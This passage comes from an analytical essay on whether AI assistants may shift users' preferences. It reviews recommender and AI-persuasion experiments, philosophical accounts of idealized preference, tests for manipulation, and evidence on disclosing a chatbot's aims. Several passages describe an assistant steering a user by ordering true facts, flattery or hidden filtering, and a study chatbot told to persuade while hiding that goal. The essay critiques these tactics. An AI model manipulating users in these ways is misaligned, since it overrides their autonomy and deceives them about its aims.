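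In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on an imitation of YouTube, using real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, participants watched one video and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. Either two or three of the recommendations in each set took the same side as the last video. Compared with two, having three raised the share of liberal videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. With few exceptions, attitudes did not detectably change, and the exceptions were shifts of 3 and 5 points on a 100-point scale.

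These experiments could reliably detect shifts of 2 to 4 points, so they rule out large immediate effects. But the slanted version changed few of people's choices. Each person made four, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is between a quarter and half of one video per person, in a session that averaged 23 minutes. Changing the content had a larger effect. People with moderate views shifted somewhat depending on whether the researchers started them on a liberal or a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series. Moderates were affected by which side the videos took, but it made no detectable difference to participants whether the videos grew more extreme or stayed equally extreme. Liu and colleagues stress that their results don't cover months or years of exposure, or small groups who may be especially susceptible.

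Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, made a much more concentrated change. They used a browser extension to reorder X users' algorithmic feeds during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts with at least four. For one week, the extension moved flagged posts down some people's feeds, cutting exposure by 91 percent, and added more to other people's feeds, raising exposure by 23 percent.

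Among the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw less of this material felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compared each change to about three years of the trend in American society. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, however. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so we don't know whether the change lasted. Three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. In comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain, one researcher argued that the study helps reconcile the earlier results, since changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little while targeting animosity has a measurable effect.

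One week of reordering posts with an extension changed how people on X felt about the other party, but seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not. The extension nearly eliminated one kind of post and left the rest alone. X's algorithm changes many things together, adding entertainment as well as activists, and the effects of these changes on hostility may be small or may cancel out. The timing also differed, since one experiment took place at the height of an election campaign and the other more than a year before the election.

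### A campaign that retrained the recommender

The field experiment by Luo and colleagues tested a campaign meant to help people use their phones less. In spring 2022, the Chinese video platform asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised the scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed.

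The campaign backfired. In a sample of 200,000 people, the group with the boost spent 14.75 percent more time on the app at night than the control group, and 2.18 percent more time overall, although only 18 percent of the boosted group received a clip. Eight weeks after the campaign, the boosted group's night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. In their account, it had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. Their responses to the boosted clips gave it new evidence of their interest, and it adjusted their feeds. Celebrity videos gained share, as did games, anime and sports, which often appeared in the same people's feeds. The more closely a category was associated with celebrity content before the campaign, the more its share tended to grow.

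The researchers also looked separately at what the system showed people and how often they watched it, and both changed. People became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, whether or not the category was related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this to mean that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. People growing fonder of the app in general could also explain this, although live broadcasts, which a different system recommends, gained no viewers.

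The measured changes in the feed are small compared with the change in behaviour. Games gained most, rising from 3.9 to about 4.1 percent of recommendations. Better choices within categories would have to account for most of the extra viewing, but the researchers infer these choices rather than observe them. Some users may also have got used to being awake at 3 a.m. The data clearly show a change in exposure, and they are also consistent with changes in habit or preference.

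In both this experiment and the one on X, the effect probably persisted because of a record the platform stored, which was the list of followed accounts on X and the user profile on the video platform. If a feed has changed Maya's viewing in this way, she may need to clear that record to return to what she watched before, even if her tastes haven't changed.

### What people click on and what they say they want

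None of this shows whether feeds move people toward views they would endorse. One approach is to compare what a ranking system selects with what users say they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023, before the platform became X. They collected the top ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

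Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's political tweets expressed far more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.75 standard deviations), and its selection left readers feeling worse about the other political side. Yet Twitter's tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform.

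Milli and colleagues then simulated, but did not deploy, a feed that ranked the same twenty or so tweets by what each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and less partisan material, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So what people say they want in a quick survey is not the same as what they would endorse on reflection. Maya might tell her app that she never wants to see another video about farming, and later regret it.

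More recent work finds a similar gap in people's broader values. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but those the algorithm promoted from among these posts tended not to (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

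Replies may be part of the reason. People tend to like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to things that annoy them, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An angry reply could therefore bring more of what provoked it, which would provoke further replies. Epstein and colleagues propose this loop as an explanation and say that it still needs a causal test. If they are right, a feed could drift away from someone's values while those values stay the same. (A system could also gain by changing the values themselves, a problem that belongs to how developers train it.)

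### Longer periods, in simulation

Claims about the effects of years of retraining rest largely on simulations. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real records of Amazon purchases and of listening on the music site Last.fm, then simulated users making choices while a recommender repeatedly retrained on those choices. At the end, users who accepted more recommendations had often consumed a wider variety than those who accepted fewer. But the variety each group consumed shrank over time, at every level of acceptance and with every type of recommender tested.

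The study simulated its users, so it doesn't show that real people's tastes narrow, and its assumptions encourage narrowing. When simulated users choose for themselves, 40 percent of their options come from what they have consumed most, 40 percent come from what is most popular with everyone, and only 20 percent are new to them. The simulation also leaves out influences like Maya's sister, who has turned vegetarian.

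## Can anyone know what a person would endorse?

So far we have assumed that the assistant is right that full reflection would take Maya to 70. What people click on and say they want is poor evidence for such an estimate. Better evidence would not be enough, because philosophers disagree about what "full reflection" means, and on most definitions it can lead the same person to more than one answer. An assistant can rarely defend a single number, though it can often defend a claim about the direction Maya would approve of, or about the next small step.

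### What the estimate is an estimate of

The simplest account of endorsement involves no prediction. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a theory of free will that sorts desires by level. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a second-order desire as a desire to have some ordinary, first-order desire, which makes it a kind of meta-preference. A second-order volition is stronger, since it is a wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Maya craves bacon, but she may want her concern for her health to decide what she cooks. Frankfurt's test takes Maya as she is today, without idealizing her, and identifies which of her existing desires she stands behind.

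An assistant can find out what a person endorses by asking her. But her answer covers only what she endorses now, so the assistant can't learn from it whether she would endorse a view she doesn't yet hold. She may also not care which of her desires moves her, and then she has no endorsement to report. Frankfurt called such a person a "wanton", and many people are probably like that about what they eat for lunch.

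Philosophers developed full-information accounts to define what is good for a person by what she would desire if she were better informed. What is good for her isn't quite the same as what she would endorse, but the same method can be applied to both. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) reconstructs the reasoning behind these accounts. If whatever I desire is good for me, then a strong drug is good for me when I want it and know nothing of its long-term effects, which is absurd. So the definition should refer to what I would desire if I had the relevant information, could understand it, knew from experience what my options were like, and reasoned well about means to my ends.

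Richard Brandt's 1979 version starts with a person's current desires and tests them through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at the right moments, and nobody presses any values on her. Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational. For Maya, these would be desires for whatever she still wants to eat after picturing the facts about farms, cholesterol and climate in this way.

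But this process may turn Maya into someone very different. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's fully informed counterpart has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The counterpart's wish to tackle a hard problem is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer. Peter Railton therefore asks the informed self for advice. In the passage quoted in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, an ordinary person A gains complete knowledge and unlimited imagination and becomes A+, and we ask what A+ would want A to want. For Maya, we would start with her psychology and circumstances, add all the facts, and ask what the better-informed Maya would want the present one to want. Different people can get different answers, and Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, expects that no one kind of life will suit everybody.

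Shemmer points out that the adviser needs some standard for giving advice. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that shows what John wants, not what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, an informed Maya who has come to love pigs might want the present Maya to eat less meat for the pigs' sake. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence here means promoting Maya's good, which is what we were trying to define.

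Shemmer suggests a more modest requirement, that the adviser must be able, in principle, to justify the advice to the actual person or to someone she has good reason to trust. Advice that fails this test "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". Suppose your informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. It would like you to convert too, but it can't give you a reason that you should accept. Part of Maya's 40 points may be like this. The facts about beef are relevant to her existing concern for the climate, but if the facts about pigs merely permit her to start caring about pigs, the assistant can't use her future affection for them as a reason now. Shemmer thinks a test this strict leaves out some of what we ordinarily count as a person's good. That omission seems acceptable in a test of what an assistant may push her toward.

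### How far ahead to look

Yudkowsky (2004) wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to specify what a superintelligent AI should do on behalf of humanity, but his basic example is simple. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so there is a clear sense in which Fred wants box B.

The input to Yudkowsky's procedure is a detailed model of the person's mind, plus whatever else the AI knows. The procedure then works out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". The output is the set of wishes on which these improved people agree. For each person, Yudkowsky also proposes three measures of how far to trust the result, which he calls ad hoc:

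- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. Maya's might be 70, or it might depend on something nobody can foresee.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A muddled person wants a banana if she doesn't get one and doesn't want it if she does.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At medium distance she would need long education and argument, after which the result would seem obvious. At long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

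How far an AI extrapolates a person's wishes matters most for an everyday assistant. Yudkowsky says that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligence, for which he thinks different precautions are appropriate, but an assistant that plans dinners from a few months of conversation is much closer to the human helper than to a superintelligence.

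He also thinks the values of our distant future selves give us more reason to be cautious than to act on those values now. Suppose our far-future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason not to let anyone destroy all the cheesecakes. Likewise, a shaky estimate that Maya would end up vegan doesn't justify steering her toward veganism, but it might justify cautioning her before she puts her savings into a pig farm.

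### Lives known only from the inside

Every idealizing account needs someone who can compare one way of living with another, and Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that there may be no such person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, separates two arguments. One is that Maya might not care what her ideal adviser wants. The adviser needs empathy to grasp how much someone hurts her friends by listing their faults, but a person without empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants. Norlin treats this as a question about how real people would react. It is one of the easier questions for an assistant, which can ask Maya whether she would care.

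The other argument is that the adviser could not exist. You have to be a certain kind of person to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and a different kind to fully appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concludes that the approach is unworkable. An adviser who samples the lives one after another and remembers them all won't experience the later lives the way someone who had known nothing else would. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she will have verdicts from different points of view, with no guarantee that they agree.

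Sobel's argument has two good replies. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, observes that it depends on the adviser never making a mistake. We don't demand that of any other judgement. The philosopher Stephen Campbell, whom the post discusses, compares lives in pairs and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do when they rank flavours of ice cream. The second reply, Norlin's, is to require less information. If "fully informed" meant knowing all that the person herself is capable of knowing, we would no longer need the impossible adviser.

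I think these replies work for most of what Maya has to decide. She is comparing two ways of eating, not every life open to her, and she has had vegetarian dinners before. The replies work less well for a change in what she cares about. Moving from indifference to concern for pigs is a small version of Rosati's choice between obtuseness and sympathy, and Maya will describe the same bacon sandwich differently depending on whether she cares about pigs.

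The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related difficulty that doesn't depend on an ideal adviser. She argues that some experiences teach you something you could not have learned any other way, and also change what you care about. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. You can't evaluate the outcome by imagining it, because you don't know what it will be like. You also can't simply rely on your present preferences, because the experience will replace some of them. Paul suggests asking whether you want to discover who you would become.

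One reply is that Maya can ask people who already live that way, such as her vegetarian sister. Anton Tupa, another philosopher discussed in *Against utilitarianism*, goes further and doubts that knowing what something is like is an important part of evaluating it. A person can know that prison is bad without having been imprisoned. Maya can also give up meat for a month as a trial, which isn't possible with parenthood.

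Testimony and trials still fail when making a choice would lead someone to prefer the alternative. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. Similarly, Maya might miss lamb if she gave it up and feel guilty if she kept eating it. This is what Yudkowsky calls muddle, and even a perfect forecast would not reveal a settled view for the assistant to move her toward. The assistant can help her most by telling her that she has no such view.

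### Two orders, two answers

Suppose Maya thinks clearly and spends several weeks considering how farmers keep pigs, how beef affects the climate, and what her family's lamb dinners mean to her. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is familiar from ordinary life.

| One order | Rating | Another order | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | 30 | Starting view | 30 |
| She learns how farmers keep pigs and begins to care about them | 50 | She thinks about the family dinners and decides they are worth protecting | 20 |
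| She learns about beef and the climate | 65 | She learns about beef and the climate | 35 |
| She thinks about the family dinners and decides that the company matters more than the lamb | 70 | She learns how farmers keep pigs and decides mainly to buy from better farms | 45 |

In both cases she ends up with the same information, and nobody has lied to her or hurried her. But what she considers early shapes how she sees the rest, so the lamb dinners become either an obstacle to work around or a commitment, depending on the order.

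Which of these is her reflective view? We could let Maya choose the order, but she may have no preference, or may change her mind when she sees where it leads. We could ask the reflective Maya to choose, but the one at 70 is glad she began with the pigs, and the one at 45 is glad she began with her family. Both are endorsing the order only in retrospect, and a manipulator could produce that kind of endorsement too. If we asked more versions of Maya to check the result, we would still have to decide how they should reflect.

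The philosopher David Enoch, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, explains why we can't settle the matter as we would a factual question. We check that a watch has a good battery because we want it to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If two well-kept watches disagree, at least one is wrong. But if Maya's reflective view is whatever good reflection produces, there is no independent fact that could make either 45 or 70 wrong.

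One reply is that the two paths would meet if she went on long enough. Perhaps the Maya at 45 would keep being bothered by the pigs. That may be true of some people and some questions, but I know of no reason to expect it in general. A better reply is to accept some vagueness. Some people are bald, even though no exact number of hairs makes someone bald. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* draws the same conclusion about lives: if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, the two lives may be incomparable.

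On this view, the assistant can claim that the preference Maya would endorse falls within a range. If all the plausible orders end between 45 and 70, moving her from 30 to 45 brings her closer to every possible endpoint. Moving her past 45 brings her closer to some and further from others, so the assistant can no longer justify the change by saying she would endorse it. In the example, the climate facts add 15 points in either order because they bear on something she already cares about. Changes of that kind should usually depend less on order than changes that come from developing a new concern.

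The assistant has to be honest about the range. Three considerations can come in six orders, but twenty can come in more than two quintillion, and the assistant will have simulated only a handful of them, using an imperfect model of Maya. It should look hardest for the orders that lead her to the low end of the range. By deciding what she hears about first, the assistant can also choose where she ends up while telling her only the truth. She may not notice this, and she will sincerely endorse the result.

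### Judging a step instead of an endpoint

If we are uncertain which values a person would eventually endorse, it may be easier to ask whether a particular change is an improvement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a method for this. They wanted to combine many people's values into a guide for training AI models without averaging those values, since an average would discard what people learn as their values change.

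A chatbot first interviews each participant about a situation and writes a "values card". The card lists what the person pays attention to when making that kind of choice, and includes only things that matter to them for their own sake. A card is more specific than a word like "freedom". For example, when asked how an AI should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, some people wanted it to encourage her own choice without imposing an agenda, while others wanted it to help her find people with more life experience.

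Participants then see two cards and a context, and judge which value is wiser in that context. By the paper's definition, a person considers a new value wiser than an old one if she no longer needs the old one in that context once she has learned to choose by the new one. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance the old one against something else. The *moral graph* collects these judgements, each linking one value to a wiser one in a given context, and participants can make them without a theory of where the links finally lead.

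Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although no one had named these people as experts beforehand. This partly answers Paul, because it gives weight to people who have had the experience.

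For Maya, the context might be Sunday dinner with her family. Her current value is to serve the dishes everyone remembers from childhood. A value that might replace it is to cook so that everyone at the table, including her sister, feels at home. If Maya tries cooking that way and finds it keeps what she loved about the old dinners, she has reason to call the change a gain, and the assistant doesn't need to know whether she would finish at 45 or 70.

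The trial shows that people accept the process, but not that the values they preferred are wiser. The graph also records what other people think, so it can only suggest steps for Maya to judge herself. And it doesn't remove the dependence on order. Every step in both columns of her table might pass the test, and a long chain of such steps could still leave her with preferences she would have refused if she had seen them at the start. An assistant that relies on steps should therefore also tell her, as well as it can, where they tend to lead.

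The definition of "wiser" also takes time to apply. Maya has to learn to choose by a new value before she can say she no longer needs the old one, and for Sunday dinners that probably takes several Sundays. If an assistant took her through four such changes in one evening, it might be right about all of them, but she would not have had time to check even the first.

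## Which ways of changing someone's mind respect their autonomy?

Even an assistant that makes only the changes to Maya's preferences that she would endorse has to choose how to make them. Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a method of influence respects autonomy, meaning that a person governs her own life by preferences that are her own. Giving her accurate evidence passes all the leading tests, at least when she has time to weigh it, and flattery fails most of them. In recent experiments, people shifted about half as far when they knew what a chatbot was trying to do.

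To keep the direction out of dispute, suppose the assistant wants to take Maya from 30 only as far as 45, the lowest point at which her reflection might plausibly end. It could use any of these methods:

- *Evidence.* It gives her accurate figures on beef and the climate, with sources.
- *A story.* It tells her, truthfully, about a sow that spent most of her life in a crate too narrow to turn round in.
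- *Flattery.* It tells her that she is far more thoughtful than its other users, and that thoughtful people come round to eating less meat.
- *A filter.* It quietly drops meat dishes from her meal suggestions.

### Four tests of the means

The simplest test is whether the influence bypasses Maya's reasoning. Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives subliminal advertising and hypnosis as clear cases, if they worked as well as people imagine, but guilt trips and nagging would pass the test. So would the four methods in Maya's case. Flattery works only if she understands it, and even with the filter she chooses among the dishes she sees.

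A looser version of the test rules out any influence that isn't itself a reason. That excludes the flattery, but it may also exclude the story, graphic warnings about smoking, and appeals to the Golden Rule. We could allow the story by counting fitting emotions as part of reasoning. But then we would need a way to tell which emotions fit, which is most of what we wanted the test for.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) proposes that manipulation is hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, and that person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. The paper's reason is that people can allow for an influence they know about. If Maya notices that her butcher's free recipe cards all feature beef, she can take that into account. She can't do the same with the filter, so it is clearly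 manipulation by this definition. The flattery also counts as manipulation, but only until she sees what the praise is for.

But some manipulation is open. Susser and colleagues suspect that an obvious guilt trip is a failed attempt at a hidden one, which is plausible for guilt trips but not for a teenager nagging for a phone. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, raises a different objection. It argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology takes away people's autonomy. That seems right about small cases, since Maya still governs her own life if the planner hides one lasagne.

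Under the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 test, to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it settles on something less relevant, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. This test works well for Maya's story. If the sow's life was typical of the farms that supply Maya's pork, Maya's distress suits the facts. If the assistant searched for the worst farm in the country so that she would picture them all that way, it manipulated her, even though every sentence was true.

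Noggle meant the influencer's own standards, but an AI system may not have any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out many variations of a website and keeps whatever most increases some behaviour. It could arrive at tactics we would call manipulative in a human, without anyone intending them. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that influence is manipulative if the influencer is negligent, meaning that it disregards whether its method reveals reasons to the person. On that view, an assistant that tells Maya the sow's story only because such stories have worked on other users is manipulating her, even if the story is typical. Klenk's account is probably the most useful one for AI, since we can investigate how developers selected a system's methods without first deciding whether the system has intentions.

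The last test concerns how a preference came about. If Maya's approval of a desire makes it her own, we have to ask what makes the approval her own, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this regress as a standard objection to theories like Frankfurt's. Requiring all her desires to fit together doesn't help because, as Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History*, thorough enough conditioning could produce a whole life of coherent desires.

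Christman therefore proposes three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance does not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

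Under these conditions, Maya's new taste for lentils is her own if she would laugh on discovering the filter and leave it on, but not if she would be furious. Christman accepts this, arguing that however strange a process is, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants it to form her choices. The second condition is a weak point. After a year of flattery, Maya might no longer resist it, and the test catches this only if we already count flattery as something that inhibits reflection.

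| Method | Gets round her reasoning? | Hidden? | Aims at faulty beliefs, attention or emotions? | Would she resist if she saw the process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | No | No | No, unless the selection misleads | Probably not |
| True story | Only on the loose version | No, if she knows why she is hearing it | Depends on whether it is typical | Probably not |
| Flattery | Only on the loose version | Until she sees its purpose | Yes | Probably |
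| Filter | Partly | Yes | Yes, if she takes the list to be complete | Depends on her |

None of these tests involves speed, but it comes up in a related argument about whether moral responsibility depends on how a person came to have their desires. Frankfurt held that if someone wholeheartedly stands behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" when judging his moral responsibility. Mele (2025) argues against this in *Moral Responsibility* with the case of an exceptionally kind person who worked hard to become kind. Manipulators give her a ruthless killer's values overnight, and she acts on them the next morning. Most people hesitate to hold her responsible.

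Mele's formal condition covers values that manipulation has "suddenly and radically transformed", but only if the person did not consent, her old values ruled out even wanting to do the act, and nothing is left of those values that could lead her to refuse. Maya's evening falls far short of this condition, because at 70 she can still want lamb and remember why she wants it.

Mele also imagines Athena, who springs into existence with a full set of values and the power to give up any of them. He thinks such a being, if possible, could hold those values autonomously from the first moment. If so, the suddenness of a change in values may matter mainly because it usually leaves a person unable to judge or discard the new ones.

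A method that fails one of these tests may still be justified overall. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving manipulates Tonya into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. Many people would accept what he did and still think another way would have been better. Similarly, if a filter shifts Maya's preferences toward ones she would endorse, that benefit may outweigh the fault in the method without removing it. An assistant that could have talked to her instead has little excuse for using the filter.

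### The Value Change Problem

These tests don't cover a system that stops Maya from changing. Nora Ammann's series of posts *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* does. It expands on the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, which argues against both causing illegitimate value changes and preventing legitimate ones. The argument's premises are that human values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen. A change's legitimacy depends on the process that produced it, as a political institution's does, and not on whether the new values are better.

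Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel finds it dull but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no view of jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

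Ammann judges a change by self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and whether she can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any concert. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meeting with the cult, but its methods then took away her ability to stop the process. Speed matters under this criterion because Maya can't slow or stop a change that is over before she notices it. She has more control over her evening of accurate answers, because she asks each question herself and can close the app.

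Ammann gives two reasons why blocking a change can wrong someone. A society that arbitrarily kept people from pursuits that might change them would be authoritarian. Adapting an argument of John Stuart Mill's, Ammann also argues that people should protect their ability to revise their views because they have often been mistaken about what is valuable.

Value collapse, as the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it, threatens that ability. When people turn a value into a number, they attend to what the number measures and stop noticing the rest, as students may when they focus on grades and lose their curiosity. They then miss the experiences that would have shown them the number was too narrow. An AI system that optimises the number makes this worse. Maya's rating of 30 could have this effect if her planner treated it as a complete measure of what she wants from food.

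Finley's case is the hard one. Nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz either, and the company chose the videos for its own commercial reasons. Ammann concludes that the change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and offers self-determination as a starting point for a theory. The lack of a clear verdict leaves a large gap, because most of what AI products do to people looks more like Finley's case than like Daniel's or Elsa's. Even Daniel's case is less simple than it seems, because his hunch about jazz probably came from his friend. An assistant could similarly give Maya a hunch about vegetarian cooking and then help her follow it "freely".

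A reader of the posts objected that some changes may be dangerous to stop halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge, but still acceptable if the person would endorse them both now and after full reflection. Ammann replied that we don't know what a fully informed self would accept, or whether there is only one such self. Relying on self-determination means giving up some good changes, even pressing a button that would make everyone peaceful. The reply is persuasive in the case of an assistant that can usually estimate only a range for Maya's reflective view, but it doesn't settle how much self-direction is enough for Finley.

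### Evidence that arrives too fast to check

Evidence did well on every test, assuming Maya could weigh it. Susser and colleagues define rational persuasion as offering someone "reasons they can think about and evaluate". The unrestricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made about 37 checkable claims in 14 minutes. At that pace, Maya would get a new claim about every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check one while reading the next.

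This could still count as reasoning with someone. Patients rarely check what their doctors tell them, and relying on a trustworthy source is a rational way to form beliefs. But these patients believe what they hear because they trust the source, and that trust is reasonable only if it depends on whether the source deserves it. In those experiments, accuracy had little to do with persuasion. If 37 false claims would have moved Maya as far as 37 true ones, the truth of what she heard doesn't explain why she changed her mind.

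The fast, accurate assistant hasn't deceived her. Her view at the end of the evening is closer to one taken on a doctor's word than to one she worked out herself. That is legitimate if she knows it and the assistant has earned her trust. She could fairly complain if the assistant sent 37 claims *because* she couldn't examine them, when the best five would have moved her less. That would fail Klenk's negligence test, since the method would succeed because of something other than the reasons.

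An assistant could address much of the complaint without slowing down. It could tell her which two or three claims the conclusion mostly depends on, link to the sources, and mention the best evidence against those claims. Including that evidence matters at any speed, since true facts can mislead if others are left out.

### Telling people what the system is trying to do

If hiding an influence is part of what makes it wrong, disclosure should help. On 2 August 2026, the European Union began requiring chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether that information affects persuasion (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

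They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policies, mostly ones on which AI had been especially persuasive in an earlier study. The chatbot's instructions told it to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. It worked the same way for everyone, and only the notice on the screen differed:

| What participants saw | Average rise in support, on a 100-point scale |
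|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label probably had no effect because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, at least 98 percent of participants knew this afterward, and nearly 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The fuller notice disclosed which position the chatbot would push and that it had been instructed to conceal this. People who saw this notice mentally argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. They also chatted slightly longer than people who saw no notice, so they hadn't simply disengaged.

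Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the notice as a whole, so the order to conceal might have been what alarmed people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) suggests that a much simpler notice is enough. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot argued about housing policy or one of fifteen other political questions. Some participants first read a short general warning that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. In the second experiment, another group read the warning and was also told which side the chatbot would take.

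Overall, the warnings cut the change in attitudes by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 60). The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the specific one, which named the chatbot's side, reduced it by 3.5, with no detectable difference between them. The true reduction may be larger than 48 percent. The chatbot argued against most people's first answers, so part of the shift in every group was probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent.

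Showing people a process and seeing whether they resist it is close to running Christman's test for real, and about half of the influence failed. Does that make the lost half illegitimate? There is a good argument that it does. A list of facts from a source with orders to argue one side is weaker evidence than the same list from a source that is trying to be balanced. Anyone who mistakes the first for the second will move too far, and will do so because of a false belief about the source. (Everyone in the British experiment did know that the chatbot came from a campaign for the policy, which makes it surprising that the fuller notice mattered so much.)

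But a warning can also make people change their minds too little. The general warning worked about as well as the specific one, so people may have discounted everything the chatbot told them, including good evidence. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in generative AI overall, but they did not settle whether warnings would also weaken the influence of accurate and helpful AI. A similar warning made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*, which is mildly encouraging, although that experiment could have missed even a halving of the effect. An influence that persists after disclosure is also not necessarily legitimate, since some of the remaining 6.3 points could rest on false claims.

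So we can't tell from the shrinkage alone how much of Maya's change she could object to. She has a better complaint against the concealment. Suppose she would discount her assistant's facts about beef too heavily if she knew it was trying to change her mind. She would be misjudging how far to trust an interested source, but that judgement is hers to make. An assistant that hid its aim to avoid the discount would be making the judgement for her, when it could have shown her the sources and let her correct her own mistake.

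Disclosure also slows the shift. In the British experiment, people moved half as far with disclosure, in conversations at least as long. How long this effect would last in daily use is unknown. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that it may weaken as people get used to the notice, and Maya would see the notice above her meal plan every evening.

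## What does the debate about nudging establish?

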